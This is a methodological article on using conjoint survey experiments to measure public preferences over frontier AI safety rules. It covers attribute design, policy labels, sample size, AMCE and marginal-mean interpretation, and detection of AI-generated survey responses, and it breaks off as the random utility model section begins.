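# Conjoint surveys of public preferences over frontier AI rules, and whether policy labels change them

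## What conjoint surveys of AI rules measure

A conjoint survey is an experiment in which people judge options whose features the researchers vary at random. Companies have long used the method to find out which features of a car or a hotel matter to customers, and political scientists now use it to study how people judge candidates, immigrants and policy packages. In surveys about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), respondents typically see two packages of rules side by side and pick the one they prefer. From several thousand such picks, researchers can estimate how much each rule adds to a package's appeal and what people would accept to get it.

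The rules discussed here cover safety testing, disclosure and deployment. A testing rule specifies who checks a model for dangerous abilities before its release and whether the check is mandatory. US federal proposals circulating in June 2026 differed on whether pre-release review of the most capable models should be voluntary or mandatory, according to the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group that polls American voters.

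Disclosure rules require developers to publish information such as their test results or their plans for handling serious risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

A deployment limit delays, stages or bars the release of a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Companies sometimes impose such limits on themselves. In April 2026, as AIPI notes, the developer Anthropic gave only a vetted group of defensive partners access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities in widely used software.

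### Why approval figures do not rank the rules

The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about a rule of each kind on 18 and 19 June 2026. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% backed mandatory disclosure of safety-test results, 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% backed giving the federal government the power to block the release of a risky system. (The firm's other write-ups give 81% for the last figure, presumably because of rounding.) Democrats and Republicans differed by at most four percentage points on each rule, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

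These figures are useful to a legislator who wonders whether a disclosure bill will meet public resistance, but much less useful to one who can pass only one of the three rules. If 89%, 89% and 80% of the same people support the three rules, at least 58% must support all three, and the headline figures don't show how that majority would rank them. The strength of support offers a hint, since 55% strongly supported disclosure, 53% independent review and 45% the power to block. But these answers still don't show which rule someone who strongly supports two of them would drop.

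Respondents also did not have to consider that a review might delay a useful product or that a blocked release might eliminate jobs. They could not decline to answer, because the full questionnaire, in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), has only four options for these items, two for support and two for opposition. Many people did not take a side when other questions in the same survey gave them that option. On whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, 35% were not sure. On whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. Some of the 89% probably do not hold their view strongly.

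A pollster can make respondents compare two options in a single question. AIPI asked voters to choose between voluntary and required review, and they preferred required review by nearly three to one. The result is useful, though AIPI campaigns on the subject, but it only ranks two versions of one rule. We can't tell from it whether those voters want required review more than they want published test results.

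Similar findings predate 2026. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public-opinion research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, focusing on North America and Europe. It found general support for a broad range of AI rules. In American surveys from July 2023, for instance, 65% wanted models to be shown to be safe before release, 64% wanted licences, evaluations and audits for AI producers, and 77% wanted companies to commit to security testing before deployment. Even when a rule lacked majority support, supporters usually outnumbered opponents, and many people were undecided. The review cautions that surveys tend not to show people the trade-offs between policies, and that there is too little research on how AI policy fares against other political issues.

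Separate questions can also produce answers that are hard to reconcile. In a British poll of May 2023 that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 66% had little or no confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 69% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively. A person can hold both views and still want regulation. To find out whether she would prefer a rule enforced by the government or one enforced by a company, researchers have to ask her to choose between them.

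### Attributes, levels and choices

If a survey describes a whole bill and asks respondents whether they like it, researchers can't tell which parts led to their approval. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto call this problem aliasing in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. They illustrate it with an earlier experiment on attitudes to immigration, in which researchers simultaneously varied the face, name and country of origin of the immigrant in a news story. Readers reacted differently to the two versions, but the researchers could not separate the effect of the name from that of the country, or from whatever readers assumed about the person's education or religion. Varying one feature at a time solves this problem, but it is slow and expensive, and people who concentrate on a single feature may answer differently from people who weigh several at once.

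A conjoint survey varies many features together and relies on chance to keep them apart. Here is an invented example of what a respondent might see:

| | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| **Who tests the model before release** | An independent body | The developer |
| **What the developer publishes** | A summary of the test results | The full test results |
| **Limits on release** | The government may block release | None |
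| **Effect on average household income** | $300 a year lower | No change |
| *Which package do you prefer?* | [ ] | [ ] |
| *How strongly do you oppose or support each package? (1–7)* | | |

Each of the first four rows is an attribute, a feature of the policy. The entries in a row are levels, the values the attribute can take. A column of levels, one for each attribute, makes a profile, a complete policy package. The whole screen, with its two profiles and its questions, is a choice task.

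Anyone who picks Package A accepts a less complete publication and a lower income to get an independent tester and a government veto. Researchers can't tell from this one choice which of the two benefits persuaded them. So each respondent completes several tasks, and a computer draws the levels again for each one. If testing, publication and release limits had three levels each and income had four, there would be 108 possible packages, and each respondent would see only a fraction of them.

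The random draw makes the answers interpretable. Suppose 2,000 people each complete six tasks, comparing two packages in each, for a total of 24,000 packages. About 8,000 packages will have an independent tester, and about 8,000 will leave testing to the developer. Since the computer drew the other rows separately, both groups contain nearly the same mix of publication rules, release limits and income effects. If people chose 57% of the packages in the first group and 43% in the second, the only systematic difference that could explain the gap is who does the testing. Researchers call the 57% a marginal mean and the 14-point difference an average marginal component effect, or AMCE.

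Researchers can also sort the same 24,000 packages by income. If losing $300 a year lowered the share chosen by 14 points, as much as replacing independent testing with testing by the developer, then independent testing would be worth roughly $300 a year more to these respondents, on average, than testing by the developer. This willingness to trade can't be read from an approval rating. Estimating it requires income to have its own row, so that it varies separately from the rules. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, showed 503 Americans fifteen pairs of imaginary Democratic presidential candidates. One possible position on climate change was a ban on fossil fuels after 2040 that would reduce economic growth by 5%. Because the ban always came with the same 5% reduction, this design can show whether the position helps a candidate, but it can't separate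 dislike of the ban from dislike of its cost.

The two questions at the bottom of the table measure different things. In a forced choice, respondents must pick one package, much as voters must in an election. This reveals priorities even among people who like everything on offer, which the Verasight questions can't show. But because respondents always choose one of the two packages, the average share is always 50%, even when they would reject both. A rating of each package, usually on a seven-point scale, measures the absolute level of support or opposition. Many studies ask for both, including Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), a seven-country conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* on the aims, authors and level of AI regulation.

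Conjoint surveys may also draw more candid answers about safety. Telling a pollster that you oppose safety testing is a little awkward, but a respondent who chooses a package without it can point to other reasons, such as higher income. Early evidence cited by Bansak and colleagues suggests that conjoint designs reduce the pull towards socially acceptable answers, though whether this holds for AI rules is a guess.

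A conjoint survey measures stated preferences among the packages that the researchers chose to build. It can't show whether an attribute they left out matters. People who see income losses of at most $600 may also treat money as a minor concern, when losses of $6,000 would have outweighed every other attribute. A finding that testing is "more important" than income therefore applies only to the levels shown in the survey.

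The method takes its name from "conjoint measurement", a branch of mathematical psychology in which R. Duncan Luce, John Tukey and Amos Tversky worked out in the 1960s how one might break complex judgements into basic factors. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea to marketing in 1971, where it caught on because having customers judge products on paper is far easier than building a prototype of every car. Sociologists and economists developed similar methods, such as "factorial surveys" and "stated choice methods". Respondents often worked through dozens of printed profiles, and analysts had to make strict assumptions about how the attributes combined. A few political scientists were already using the method, in one case to study German voters' views on eurozone bailout packages, when Hainmueller and colleagues published their paper in 2014. They showed that, with fully random levels,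 researchers can estimate the effect of each attribute without assuming any particular theory of how people decide. Online surveys had made it easy to randomise the profiles, and conjoint experiments spread quickly through political science.

### Labels and frames

The packages so far have had no names, but real policies do. Legislators give a bill a title, newspapers name it after its sponsor, and opponents give it a nickname. A policy label is a name or short tag that leaves the policy's content unchanged. A frame goes further by stressing some considerations over others or adding information.

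The Verasight survey included a test of a label. Half of the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a law requiring AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. The other half read the same sentence with "a Senator" in place of his name. Verasight reports 64% support with the name (841 respondents) and 69% without it (849). Chance alone can produce a gap of about five points between groups of this size, so the overall difference is weak evidence that the name affected support. Among Republicans, support was 11 points lower with the name (48% versus 59%), though that comparison includes far fewer people.

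Suppose instead that one half had read that the fund would pay every citizen a yearly dividend, or that the law would drive AI companies abroad. Either statement would be a frame. Any change in support could then come from the new consideration, and a person who changed her answer might be reacting sensibly to something she hadn't thought of.

Frames are common in AI polling, and readers often miss them. In their review, Dreksler and colleagues quote a July 2023 question in which American voters were first told that some policymakers want government regulation because industry will move too quickly, and that others favour self-regulation because industry has more expertise. Government regulation got 57% support and self-regulation 18%. Those figures describe opinion after a short argument on each side, and a stronger or weaker argument might have shifted them. Dreksler and colleagues warn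 that people often cite such results without mentioning the arguments.

A conjoint survey can easily include a label by randomizing it along with the other features. Hainmueller and colleagues did this on a small scale in their study of presidential candidates, where "White" and "Caucasian" were separate levels of the same attribute, so any difference between them would be a response to the word. An AI survey could give the same package of rules one title in half of the tasks and another title in the rest. This comparison isolates the effect of the wording only if respondents don't read extra content into the title. If the title includes a name like Sanders, they may well imagine a fund, or a use for its money, that the question never described.

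## Designing the choice table and choosing the sample

Much of what a conjoint survey can show depends on decisions researchers make before anyone answers it. They choose the rows of the table, the wording of each entry, how many screens to show and whom to recruit. The invented table below replaces the one in the previous section as the example from here on.

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
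|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing before release** | None | By the developer | By an independent body |
| **Disclosure of known risks** | None | To a regulator | To the public |
| **Deployment limit** | None | Staged release | Release barred until tests are passed |
| **Economic benefit per household** | $200 a year | $600 a year | $1,000 a year |

The disclosure row concerns a report the developer could write even if no law required testing. The economic benefit is the extra income AI would bring the average household under the package, after any costs of the rules. Four rows with three levels each give 81 possible packages.

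### Choosing the rows

A rule belongs in the table if legislators are arguing about it and respondents might give something up to get it. Leaving out a rule that matters can distort the measured effects of other rules in a way that is easy to miss. If the table had no disclosure row, for example, some respondents would assume that an independent body publishes what it finds, and would choose packages with independent testing partly for that reason. Adding a disclosure row would then shrink the measured effect of independent testing.

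In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) call this masking, where people use an attribute they can see as a stand-in for one they can't. They point out that neither estimate is wrong. Without the disclosure row, researchers measure how people respond to independent testing when they know nothing about disclosure. That may even be the better measure if the news reports only who will do the testing.

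More rows mean more reading, though, and respondents may start taking shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing. To measure this effect, Bansak and colleagues needed filler rows, which would lengthen the table without changing what people inferred from the other rows. They showed respondents four core attributes of an imaginary Senate candidate, such as party, and asked them to guess others, such as the name of the candidate's elementary school. An attribute counted as filler if the core attributes never shifted the guesses by more than seven percentage points. They then randomly varied the number of filler rows. Even with 35 of them, respondents kept using the core attributes, which predicted choices only modestly less well. A parallel experiment with hotel rooms gave similar results.

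Some practical advice is much stricter. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), which presents an open-source platform for conjoint surveys, limits tables to six attributes with two to four levels each, on the grounds that fatigue rises sharply beyond six. The experiments are better evidence than this advice, but they concern senators and hotels, and few people have ever compared release rules for AI models. Four to six attributes therefore seems sensible for a survey about AI rules.

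Fu and Li (2024) argue in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* that experiments exaggerate effects because respondents attend to the few attributes on the screen, while in real life many other things compete for their attention. Their model predicts that an effect will shrink, or even reverse, as the number of attributes grows, and they report support for this from existing experiments and their own new ones. So if independent testing gains 14 points in a four-row table, we shouldn't expect the same gain in a referendum campaign.

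Overload also shrinks effects, so researchers who see smaller effects in a longer table can't immediately tell why. Checking whether respondents give more weight to rows near the top than to lower ones can help. This requires shuffling the row order between respondents but keeping it fixed for each person, so that nobody has to relearn the table.

### Writing the levels

*Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes a planned British conjoint survey about software that helps social workers decide which reports of possible abuse to pursue. The survey presents accuracy as counts, such as how many fewer at-risk children, out of every 100 referred, would have their cases wrongly closed. An earlier medical survey used phrases like "significantly better" and found accuracy less important than human involvement and explainability.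 Bogiatzis-Gibbons suspects that this vague wording may have hidden how much people care about accuracy.

The study registered as *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025) avoids the term "AI system" because comments in a preliminary survey showed that people understood it differently. The instructions in its registry entry instead describe a computer program that learns from past cases.

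Several entries in the example table also need precise definitions. "An independent body" could be a government agency, a university or a firm that the developer pays. "Staged release" could mean a week with a thousand users or a year with twenty. An introductory screen might define staged release as three months of access for vetted organisations, followed by general release. However, the result would then apply only to a three-month stage, and a longer one might be less popular.

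A level that is too vague tends to attract the same share of choices as the level next to it. The shares might also match because people understand the difference but don't care about it. A comprehension question, or a dozen interviews before the survey, can help distinguish these two explanations.

### What respondents assume about the rest

Even when the wording is clear, people may make assumptions about what the table leaves out. If the table had no row for economic benefit, a respondent who read that an independent body will test every model might assume that testing would slow growth. If her group's liking for tests raised support by 14 points and its fear of slower growth lowered it by 5, the estimated effect of testing would be 9 points. That would understate the value people place on the tests themselves.

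Information equivalence rules this out. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) define the condition in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Let Z be the wording that researchers vary, here 0 for no testing and 1 for independent testing, and let B be a respondent's beliefs about the background of the scenario. The condition holds if B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent. Random assignment can't guarantee this, because the beliefs change after respondents read the assigned wording.

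In a July 2015 survey of 3,080 Americans, Dafoe and his co-authors showed how badly the condition can fail. Respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons, described as either a democracy or a non-democracy, and then answered questions about ten background features, including the country's region, wealth and main religion ten years earlier. In the plainest version of the text, the word "democracy" shifted beliefs about all ten. Respondents pictured the democracy as richer and more likely to be white, Christian and allied with the United States. Asking them to think about the situation in the abstract made little difference.

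Specifying the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the shift in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but rarely eliminated it. Beliefs about religion, wealth and region still shifted. A conjoint table also states background details, so it has the same benefit and limit.

In the AI example, the money row gives respondents a figure for household income, so they have less reason to infer it from the testing row. They can still infer that strict testing means fewer jobs in their town or an advantage for China. They may also distrust the figure. If they don't believe that a package that bars releases will bring them $1,000, the money row will have a weaker effect in packages with strict limits, which researchers can test in the data.

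Whether to hold growth constant depends on the question. Strict testing may slow growth, and a politician who wants to know how voters will react to a testing bill should perhaps let them infer that it will. A researcher who wants to know what people would pay for testing has to state growth separately. Dafoe and colleagues warn that controlling for a real consequence of the factor under study can introduce bias, so researchers need to justify whichever design they choose.

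They recommend placebo tests to find the assumptions that remain. After the choice tasks, researchers could show each respondent one package with a randomly chosen testing rule and ask which party probably proposed it, or how dangerous the models it covers are. A testing rule doesn't change who proposed the law or how dangerous the models were to begin with. If respondents' answers still differ by testing rule, and the belief they were asked about affects support, part of the rule's measured effect comes from something other than testing.

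Dafoe and colleagues had more success with an "embedded natural experiment," in which the scenario attributes the difference to chance. In one version, an assassin's bullet either killed a president, which led to a military coup, or only wounded him, and democracy survived. This balanced respondents' beliefs much better than stating details did. An AI version might describe a court that upheld or struck down a testing clause because of a drafting error. But a conjoint table would need a story like this for every row, which would make it too long to read. It is more practical to state the most important details and test for the rest.

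### What the money row can show

The example offers benefits between $200 and $1,000, so two packages can differ by at most $800. Suppose that raising the benefit from $200 to $1,000 increases the share chosen by 16 points, and that replacing no testing with independent testing increases it by 12. If each dollar counts equally, independent testing is worth about $600 a year to these respondents. If independent testing instead increased the share by 24 points, the same calculation would give $1,200, but no respondent compared packages whose benefits differed by that much. The survey would then support only the conclusion that the rule is worth more than $800 on average.

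The middle level, $600, allows a modest check on the straight-line assumption. If going from $200 to $600 matters much more than going from $600 to $1,000, a single price per rule is misleading even within that range.

Every package in the table also makes households richer, so the survey can't show how people would choose if a rule left them worse off than today. This matters because people often react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size.

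The range may even affect how much people care about money. In the model that Fu and Li use, an attribute gets more weight when its values stand out. Their evidence isn't about money, so we can only guess how far this applies here. Researchers can test this by giving a random half of the respondents a wider range, say up to $5,000, and comparing the implied price of independent testing between the two halves. Without such a test, if the money row has almost no effect, that may mean the gaps between amounts are too small to notice or the figures are too hard to believe. If it decides nearly every choice, the gaps are probably too large to reveal what people think about the rules.

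### What each screen asks

Most surveys on this subject would benefit from asking for both a forced choice and a rating, because the two measure different things. Asking for both also helps check attention, since a respondent who picks Package A but rates Package B higher has probably stopped reading.

A third option, "no new law", makes the choice more like the one legislators face. But if 40% of answers go to that option, only 7,200 of 12,000 tasks show whether respondents prefer package A or B. Respondents also have to guess what existing law requires. Some may choose "no new law" because they believe testing is already required, and others because they want no rules.

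Asking in two steps avoids most of the loss. Respondents first choose between A and B, then say whether they would prefer their choice to current law. The screen should describe current law in the same four rows, including the economic benefit. If people choose "no new law" equally often whatever the packages contain, they are probably using it to finish sooner.

Giving each respondent more tasks yields more data without recruiting more people. In experiments that asked Americans to compare imaginary presidential candidates 30 times, the effects of the candidates' attributes dipped slightly after the first comparison and then hardly changed. Packages of AI rules are less familiar and may tire people sooner. Six tasks is a cautious number, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons also uses six. He then repeats the first task with the two sides swapped to see how many people choose the same program again, which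 also allows a correction for response error.

Several other checks in his plan can be used here unchanged. He estimates the effects separately for each task, for the left and right profiles, and for each row position. If the estimated effect of independent testing fell from 12 points in the first task to 4 in the sixth, the later answers would be suspect.

### Impossible packages and the mix of profiles

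One pair of levels in the example makes no sense, because a law can't require no testing and also bar release until a model passes tests. Respondents who see this package may ignore one of the two rows or invent a test of their own. The obvious fix is to discard any package with that pair and draw again, which leaves 72 of the 81 packages.

Discarding some packages left none that combine no testing with the strictest release limit, so researchers should compare "no testing" with "independent testing" only among packages with no limit or a staged release. Otherwise, only the independently tested packages would include some with the strictest limit, and the estimated effect of testing would include part of the effect of the limit.

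Excluding only packages whose rules contradict each other seems better than also excluding those that seem unlikely, such as public disclosure with no other rules. Unlikely packages are often informative because they separate rules that usually occur together. This still leaves open how often the remaining packages should appear.

Most researchers give each level an equal chance of appearing, a default that Hainmueller and colleagues suggested for cases where there is no strong reason to prefer another mix. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai found that 88% of the political science articles they reviewed did this. The mix can change an AMCE, which is an average over all the other rows. For example, if independent testing gains 6 points over no testing when there is no release limit and 18 points when release is staged, the average effect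 is 12 points with equal numbers of both. But if 90% of the bills under discussion contain no release limit, the relevant average is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 18, or 7.2 points. The mix would make no difference if the effect of testing were the same with and without a limit.

Changing how often each trait appears in the profiles can also reveal a pattern that the average hides. De la Cuesta and his co-authors reanalysed a survey by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people chose between imaginary candidates for president or Congress. Because each abortion position was equally likely to appear, two thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice, compared with 3 of the 296 Republicans in the Congress used for comparison. In the original analysis, a candidate's gender made almost no difference in congressional races. When the profiles resembled actual legislators, women had a disadvantage as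 Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

Nobody has a comparable population of AI laws to copy. Bogiatzis-Gibbons faced the same problem and used equal chances because he had no sensible data for anything else. I expect equal chances to be the best starting point for the AI example too, but researchers should also report the results under a second mix, perhaps one that resembles the bills before a legislature. De la Cuesta and colleagues show that researchers can reweight the answers afterwards, though this makes the estimates less precise.

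### How many people to ask

As before, 2,000 people completing six tasks each yield 24,000 profiles, or 8,000 for each level of a three-level attribute. For shares near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two levels is √(0.25/8,000 + 0.25/8,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives the smallest effect the survey would detect with 80% power, about 2.2 points. If the true difference were 2.2 points, four out of five surveys of this size would find it significant at the usual 5% level.

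The 2.2-point figure is slightly optimistic, because six answers from one person carry less information than answers from six people. Researchers therefore use cluster-robust standard errors, which treat each respondent's answers as a group. If clustering raised the variance by half, the smallest detectable effect would be 2.7 points. Because of the impossible package, the comparison between no testing and independent testing rests on about 6,000 profiles on each side, which raises the smallest detectable effect from 2.2 to 2.6 points before accounting for clustering.

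Adding levels requires a larger sample for the same reason. Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned for 2,211 people and six tasks, slightly more than in the example, but expected to detect only effects of at least 3 points, or 3.9 after allowing for unreliable answers. Two of his attributes have six levels, which leaves about 4,400 profiles per level, and the formula above gives almost exactly 3 points for that number. Detecting 2 points would have required 4,904 people. His £6,000 budget allowed about £2.70 per person, so the larger survey would have cost roughly £13,300.

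Market researchers often use far smaller samples. *From Prompts to Preferences* uses a rule of thumb named after Bryan Orme, which in its usual form requires each level to appear at least 500 times. In the example, 125 respondents would meet that requirement, but a survey of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more. Many differences between AI rules could be smaller than that.

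Comparisons between groups need even more data. With 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans, the smallest detectable difference between their testing effects is about 4.4 points, twice the smallest detectable effect for the whole sample. Tests of policy labels need a separate power calculation.

### Whom to ask

Most of these surveys recruit from online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questions for money. Researchers set quotas so that the sample matches the population on a few characteristics. Bogiatzis-Gibbons uses age, sex and ethnicity, and notes that the sample still isn't random, since everyone on the panel is comfortable enough online to have joined it. This is a particular worry in a survey about AI, because people who use chatbots every day may find a $1,000 benefit more believable than people who never use them, and a quota for age won't fully correct for that.

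Weights can adjust for characteristics that the quotas missed. *Advice for weighting the results of conjoint analyses/experiments*, a post on a statistics blog, recommends treating the problem like weighting in any other regression. Weights change an effect only if the groups respond differently. If independent testing gains 16 points among graduates and 8 among everyone else, a sample with equal numbers of both shows an average gain of 12 points. In a population where 35% are graduates, the correct average is 10.8. The adjustment makes the 2,000 respondents about as informative as 1,835 unweighted respondents. That loss of precision is small, but extreme weights can cause a much larger one.

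Attention checks are questions that anyone who reads them can answer. Bogiatzis-Gibbons includes two, excludes people who fail both, and plans to report whether the results differ between people who pass one and those who pass both. Placing the checks before the choice tasks is safer, because then the packages people see can't influence who stays in the sample.

Researchers should publicly preregister these rules before collecting data. The example table yields eight basic effects, two for each row. Estimating them for five groups gives forty results, of which about two would look significant by chance even if no rule mattered to anyone. A preregistration shows which comparisons the researchers had planned. They should also state in it when they will stop recruiting, since checking the results every day and stopping when they look favourable produces false findings. Researchers who want to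 check results early need methods designed for that, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) covers.

### AI-generated answers

Attention checks catch people who don't read the questions, but they can miss answers from a language model, which processes all of the text. Some respondents paste questions into a chatbot and copy the answers back, while others can let an AI agent operate the survey page. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) warns that attention checks may no longer reliably distinguish people from machines.

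How much automated agents distort the results depends on how they choose. Suppose independent testing gains 10 points over no testing among human respondents, and agents supply a tenth of the answers. If the agents choose at random, the measured effect falls to 9 points. If they always prefer independent testing and are indifferent to everything else, it rises to 14. A larger sample doesn't correct either error, and the second would be hard to notice because the agents would look like unusually consistent respondents.

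Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, combined genuine answers to three surveys with answers from several language models. Existing text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole respondent with a consistent persona. These agents still left cues in their behaviour across the survey, and a method that combined several cues scored 0.14 higher than the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This advantage may not last, because targeted prompts can hide individual cues.

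AI use is especially hard to detect in conjoint surveys because respondents mostly click, leaving text detectors little text to examine. An open question, such as what mattered most in the last choice, gives researchers some text and a record of how it was typed. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends open-ended attention checks, keystroke tracking, clear instructions and a direct question about AI use. In its experiments, asking people not to use AI had relatively little effect. Blocking copy and paste lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk, a large online marketplace for small paid tasks. Browser agents often admitted to being AI and declined surveys meant for people, but this offers little protection against someone who instructs an agent to lie.

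Automated detectors also shouldn't decide alone whom to exclude. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) examined four sets of survey data using both manual inspection and automated tools, and concluded that manual inspection remains important. It also compared the findings with and without the suspicious answers. Researchers running a conjoint survey can compare its main effects in the same way, provided they define "suspicious" before they see which answers favour testing.

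## Turning choices into preferences and trade-offs

The simplest way to analyse a conjoint survey is to count. Take the example survey again, with its 2,000 people and 24,000 packages, and, to keep the numbers round, leave in the impossible pairing of no testing with barred release. Suppose respondents chose as follows:

| Testing before release | Packages shown | Packages chosen | Share chosen |
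|---|---|---|---|
| **By an independent body** | 8,000 | 4,640 | 58% |
| **By the developer** | 8,000 | 3,840 | 48% |
| **None** | 8,000 | 3,520 | 44% |

The last column contains the marginal means. To get the marginal mean of a level, researchers divide the number of chosen packages that contain it by the number of all packages that contain it:

MM(independent) = 4,640 / 8,000 = 58%

Since the average share in a forced choice is always 50%, the 58% shows that packages with independent testing do better than the average package in the survey. It doesn't show that 58% of people would vote for a testing law.

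The AMCE compares a level with a baseline, here no testing:

AMCE(independent, none) = MM(independent) − MM(none) = 58% − 44% = 14 points

This subtraction estimates something researchers can't observe directly. Let Y(t, r, s) equal 1 if a respondent would choose a package with testing rule t and remaining features r over a rival package s, and 0 if she would choose the rival. Then

AMCE(independent, none) = E[Y(independent, r, s) − Y(none, r, s)]

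where E is the average over respondents, remaining features and rivals. Nobody sees the same screen under both testing rules. But because a computer drew the rules at random, the difference between the two shares estimates the average.

The 14-point AMCE can understate the margin by which independent testing beats no testing head to head, because a third of the rival packages also have independent testing. In those tasks, a package with independent testing wins whichever one the respondent chooses, so the share is always 50%. If independent testing won 60% of the time against testing by the developer and 64% against no testing, its marginal mean would be (50 + 60 + 64) / 3, or 58%. The head-to-head margin over no testing would be 64% to 36%, or 28 points, twice the AMCE.

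Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, recommend analysing choices instead of packages, with one row of data per task. Researchers can then read off the 64% directly and study features of the pair as a whole, such as whether the two packages come from opposing parties. The usual practice is to enter every choice twice, once for the winner and once for the loser, and correct the standard errors for the duplication. Clayton and colleagues call this busy work, but most published studies do it, so readers will usually see the 14 points instead of the 64%.

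### Comparing groups

Suppose researchers want to know whether daily chatbot users and people who never use chatbots differ in their views on testing, and they find these marginal means:

| Testing before release | Daily users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| **By an independent body** | 58% | 58% |
| **By the developer** | 48% | 54% |
| **None** | 44% | 38% |

Daily users and non-users chose packages with independent testing equally often, but they differ in what they think of the two alternatives, so which group seems keener on independent testing depends on the baseline. With no testing as the baseline, the AMCE of independent testing is 14 points among daily users and 20 among non-users. With testing by the developer as the baseline, the AMCEs are 10 and 4.

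*Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) demonstrates this problem with examples from published articles. The sign, size and statistical significance of the apparent difference between groups depend on the choice of baseline, which is often arbitrary. The AMCEs themselves are correct, and replacing no testing with independent testing does have a larger effect on non-users. But that effect does not measure how much a group likes independent testing.

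Leeper and colleagues suggest reporting marginal means for each group, together with an omnibus F-test. For this test, researchers fit one regression in which the features have the same effects in both groups and another in which the effects may differ. They then check whether the second improves the fit by more than chance would. The result doesn't depend on which level of each feature is the baseline.

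Because marginal means average 50% within each group, a strong aversion to one level raises the shares of the others. Part of the non-users' 54% for testing by the developer may therefore reflect only their dislike of no testing.

### Whether a positive effect implies a majority

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when every respondent chooses rationally. An AMCE of 14 points for independent testing therefore doesn't establish that most people want it.

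An invented survey with only two rows, testing and household benefit, is enough to produce the reversal. Sixty per cent of respondents care mainly about money. If two packages pay the same, they mildly prefer the one without testing. The other 40% care mainly about testing and look at the money only to break ties. When a package with independent testing meets one without testing, there are four possible contests:

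| Benefit with independent testing | Benefit with no testing | Share choosing independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | 40% |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 40% |
| $200 | $1,000 | 40% |
| $1,000 | $200 | 100% |

When the two packages differ on testing, the one with independent testing wins 55% of the time on average. In the other half of tasks, both packages have the same testing rule, so the win rate for that rule is always 50%. The marginal means are therefore 52.5% for independent testing and 47.5% for no testing. The AMCE of independent testing is +5 points, even though 60% of respondents prefer no testing.

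The reversal happens because the AMCE mixes the direction of a preference with its intensity. The minority chooses based on testing whenever the two options differ on it, so their AMCE is plus 50 points. The majority considers testing only when the money is equal, so their AMCE is minus 25. Weighting the two by group size gives 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25 = 5.

Defenders of the AMCE accept this arithmetic but dispute what follows from it. In his protocol, Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites the reply of Bansak and his co-authors, who include the three political scientists who introduced the AMCE. They argue that the AMCE measures a feature's effect on the share of people who choose a package, which in an election is the vote share. In the invented survey, a bill with independent testing would indeed win on average 5 points more of the vote against a randomly drawn rival than a bill without it.

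On this view, the measure should reflect how strongly people hold a preference, because real candidates and bills differ in many ways at once. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one, but handedness would hardly ever decide a vote. Its AMCE would therefore be close to zero, even though a poll that only counted how many voters preferred each candidate would make handedness look important.

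Both sides seem right to me, but about different questions. In the table of contests, independent testing gains votes on average but loses three of the four contests. A party can use the AMCE to learn which promises add to its vote share, but a legislator who wants to know whether a testing bill would survive a referendum needs the 40% in the first row instead.

How much this matters depends on the rule. Since 89% of Americans in the Verasight survey backed independent review, a hidden majority against it is unlikely. Hidden majority opposition is more plausible for a rule that bars releases, because a minority that strongly wants the rule could outweigh a larger group that mildly objects.

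Conjoint data are poorly suited to counting how many people prefer a feature. In the example design, only two in nine tasks compare a package with independent testing to one with no testing, so each respondent sees this comparison about 1.3 times in six tasks, and the packages usually differ in other ways too. A direct question about two otherwise identical packages would give a better count.

Estimating how often a package would win a majority is more feasible, but it takes a statistical model. With all 81 packages allowed, there are 27 × 27 = 729 different contests between a package with independent testing and one with no testing. About 2,670 answers leave only three or four per contest, too few to show which package would win, so researchers have to assume that the contests resemble each other in some systematic way.

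### From choices to prices

The usual assumption is a random utility model. Each respondent attaches a value, or utility, to each package and picks the package with the higher one:

U = V + ε

V is the part that depends on the rows of the table. The other part, ε, covers everything the researchers don't see, from a respondent's mood to a misread line. Suppose the survey yields these invented coefficients:

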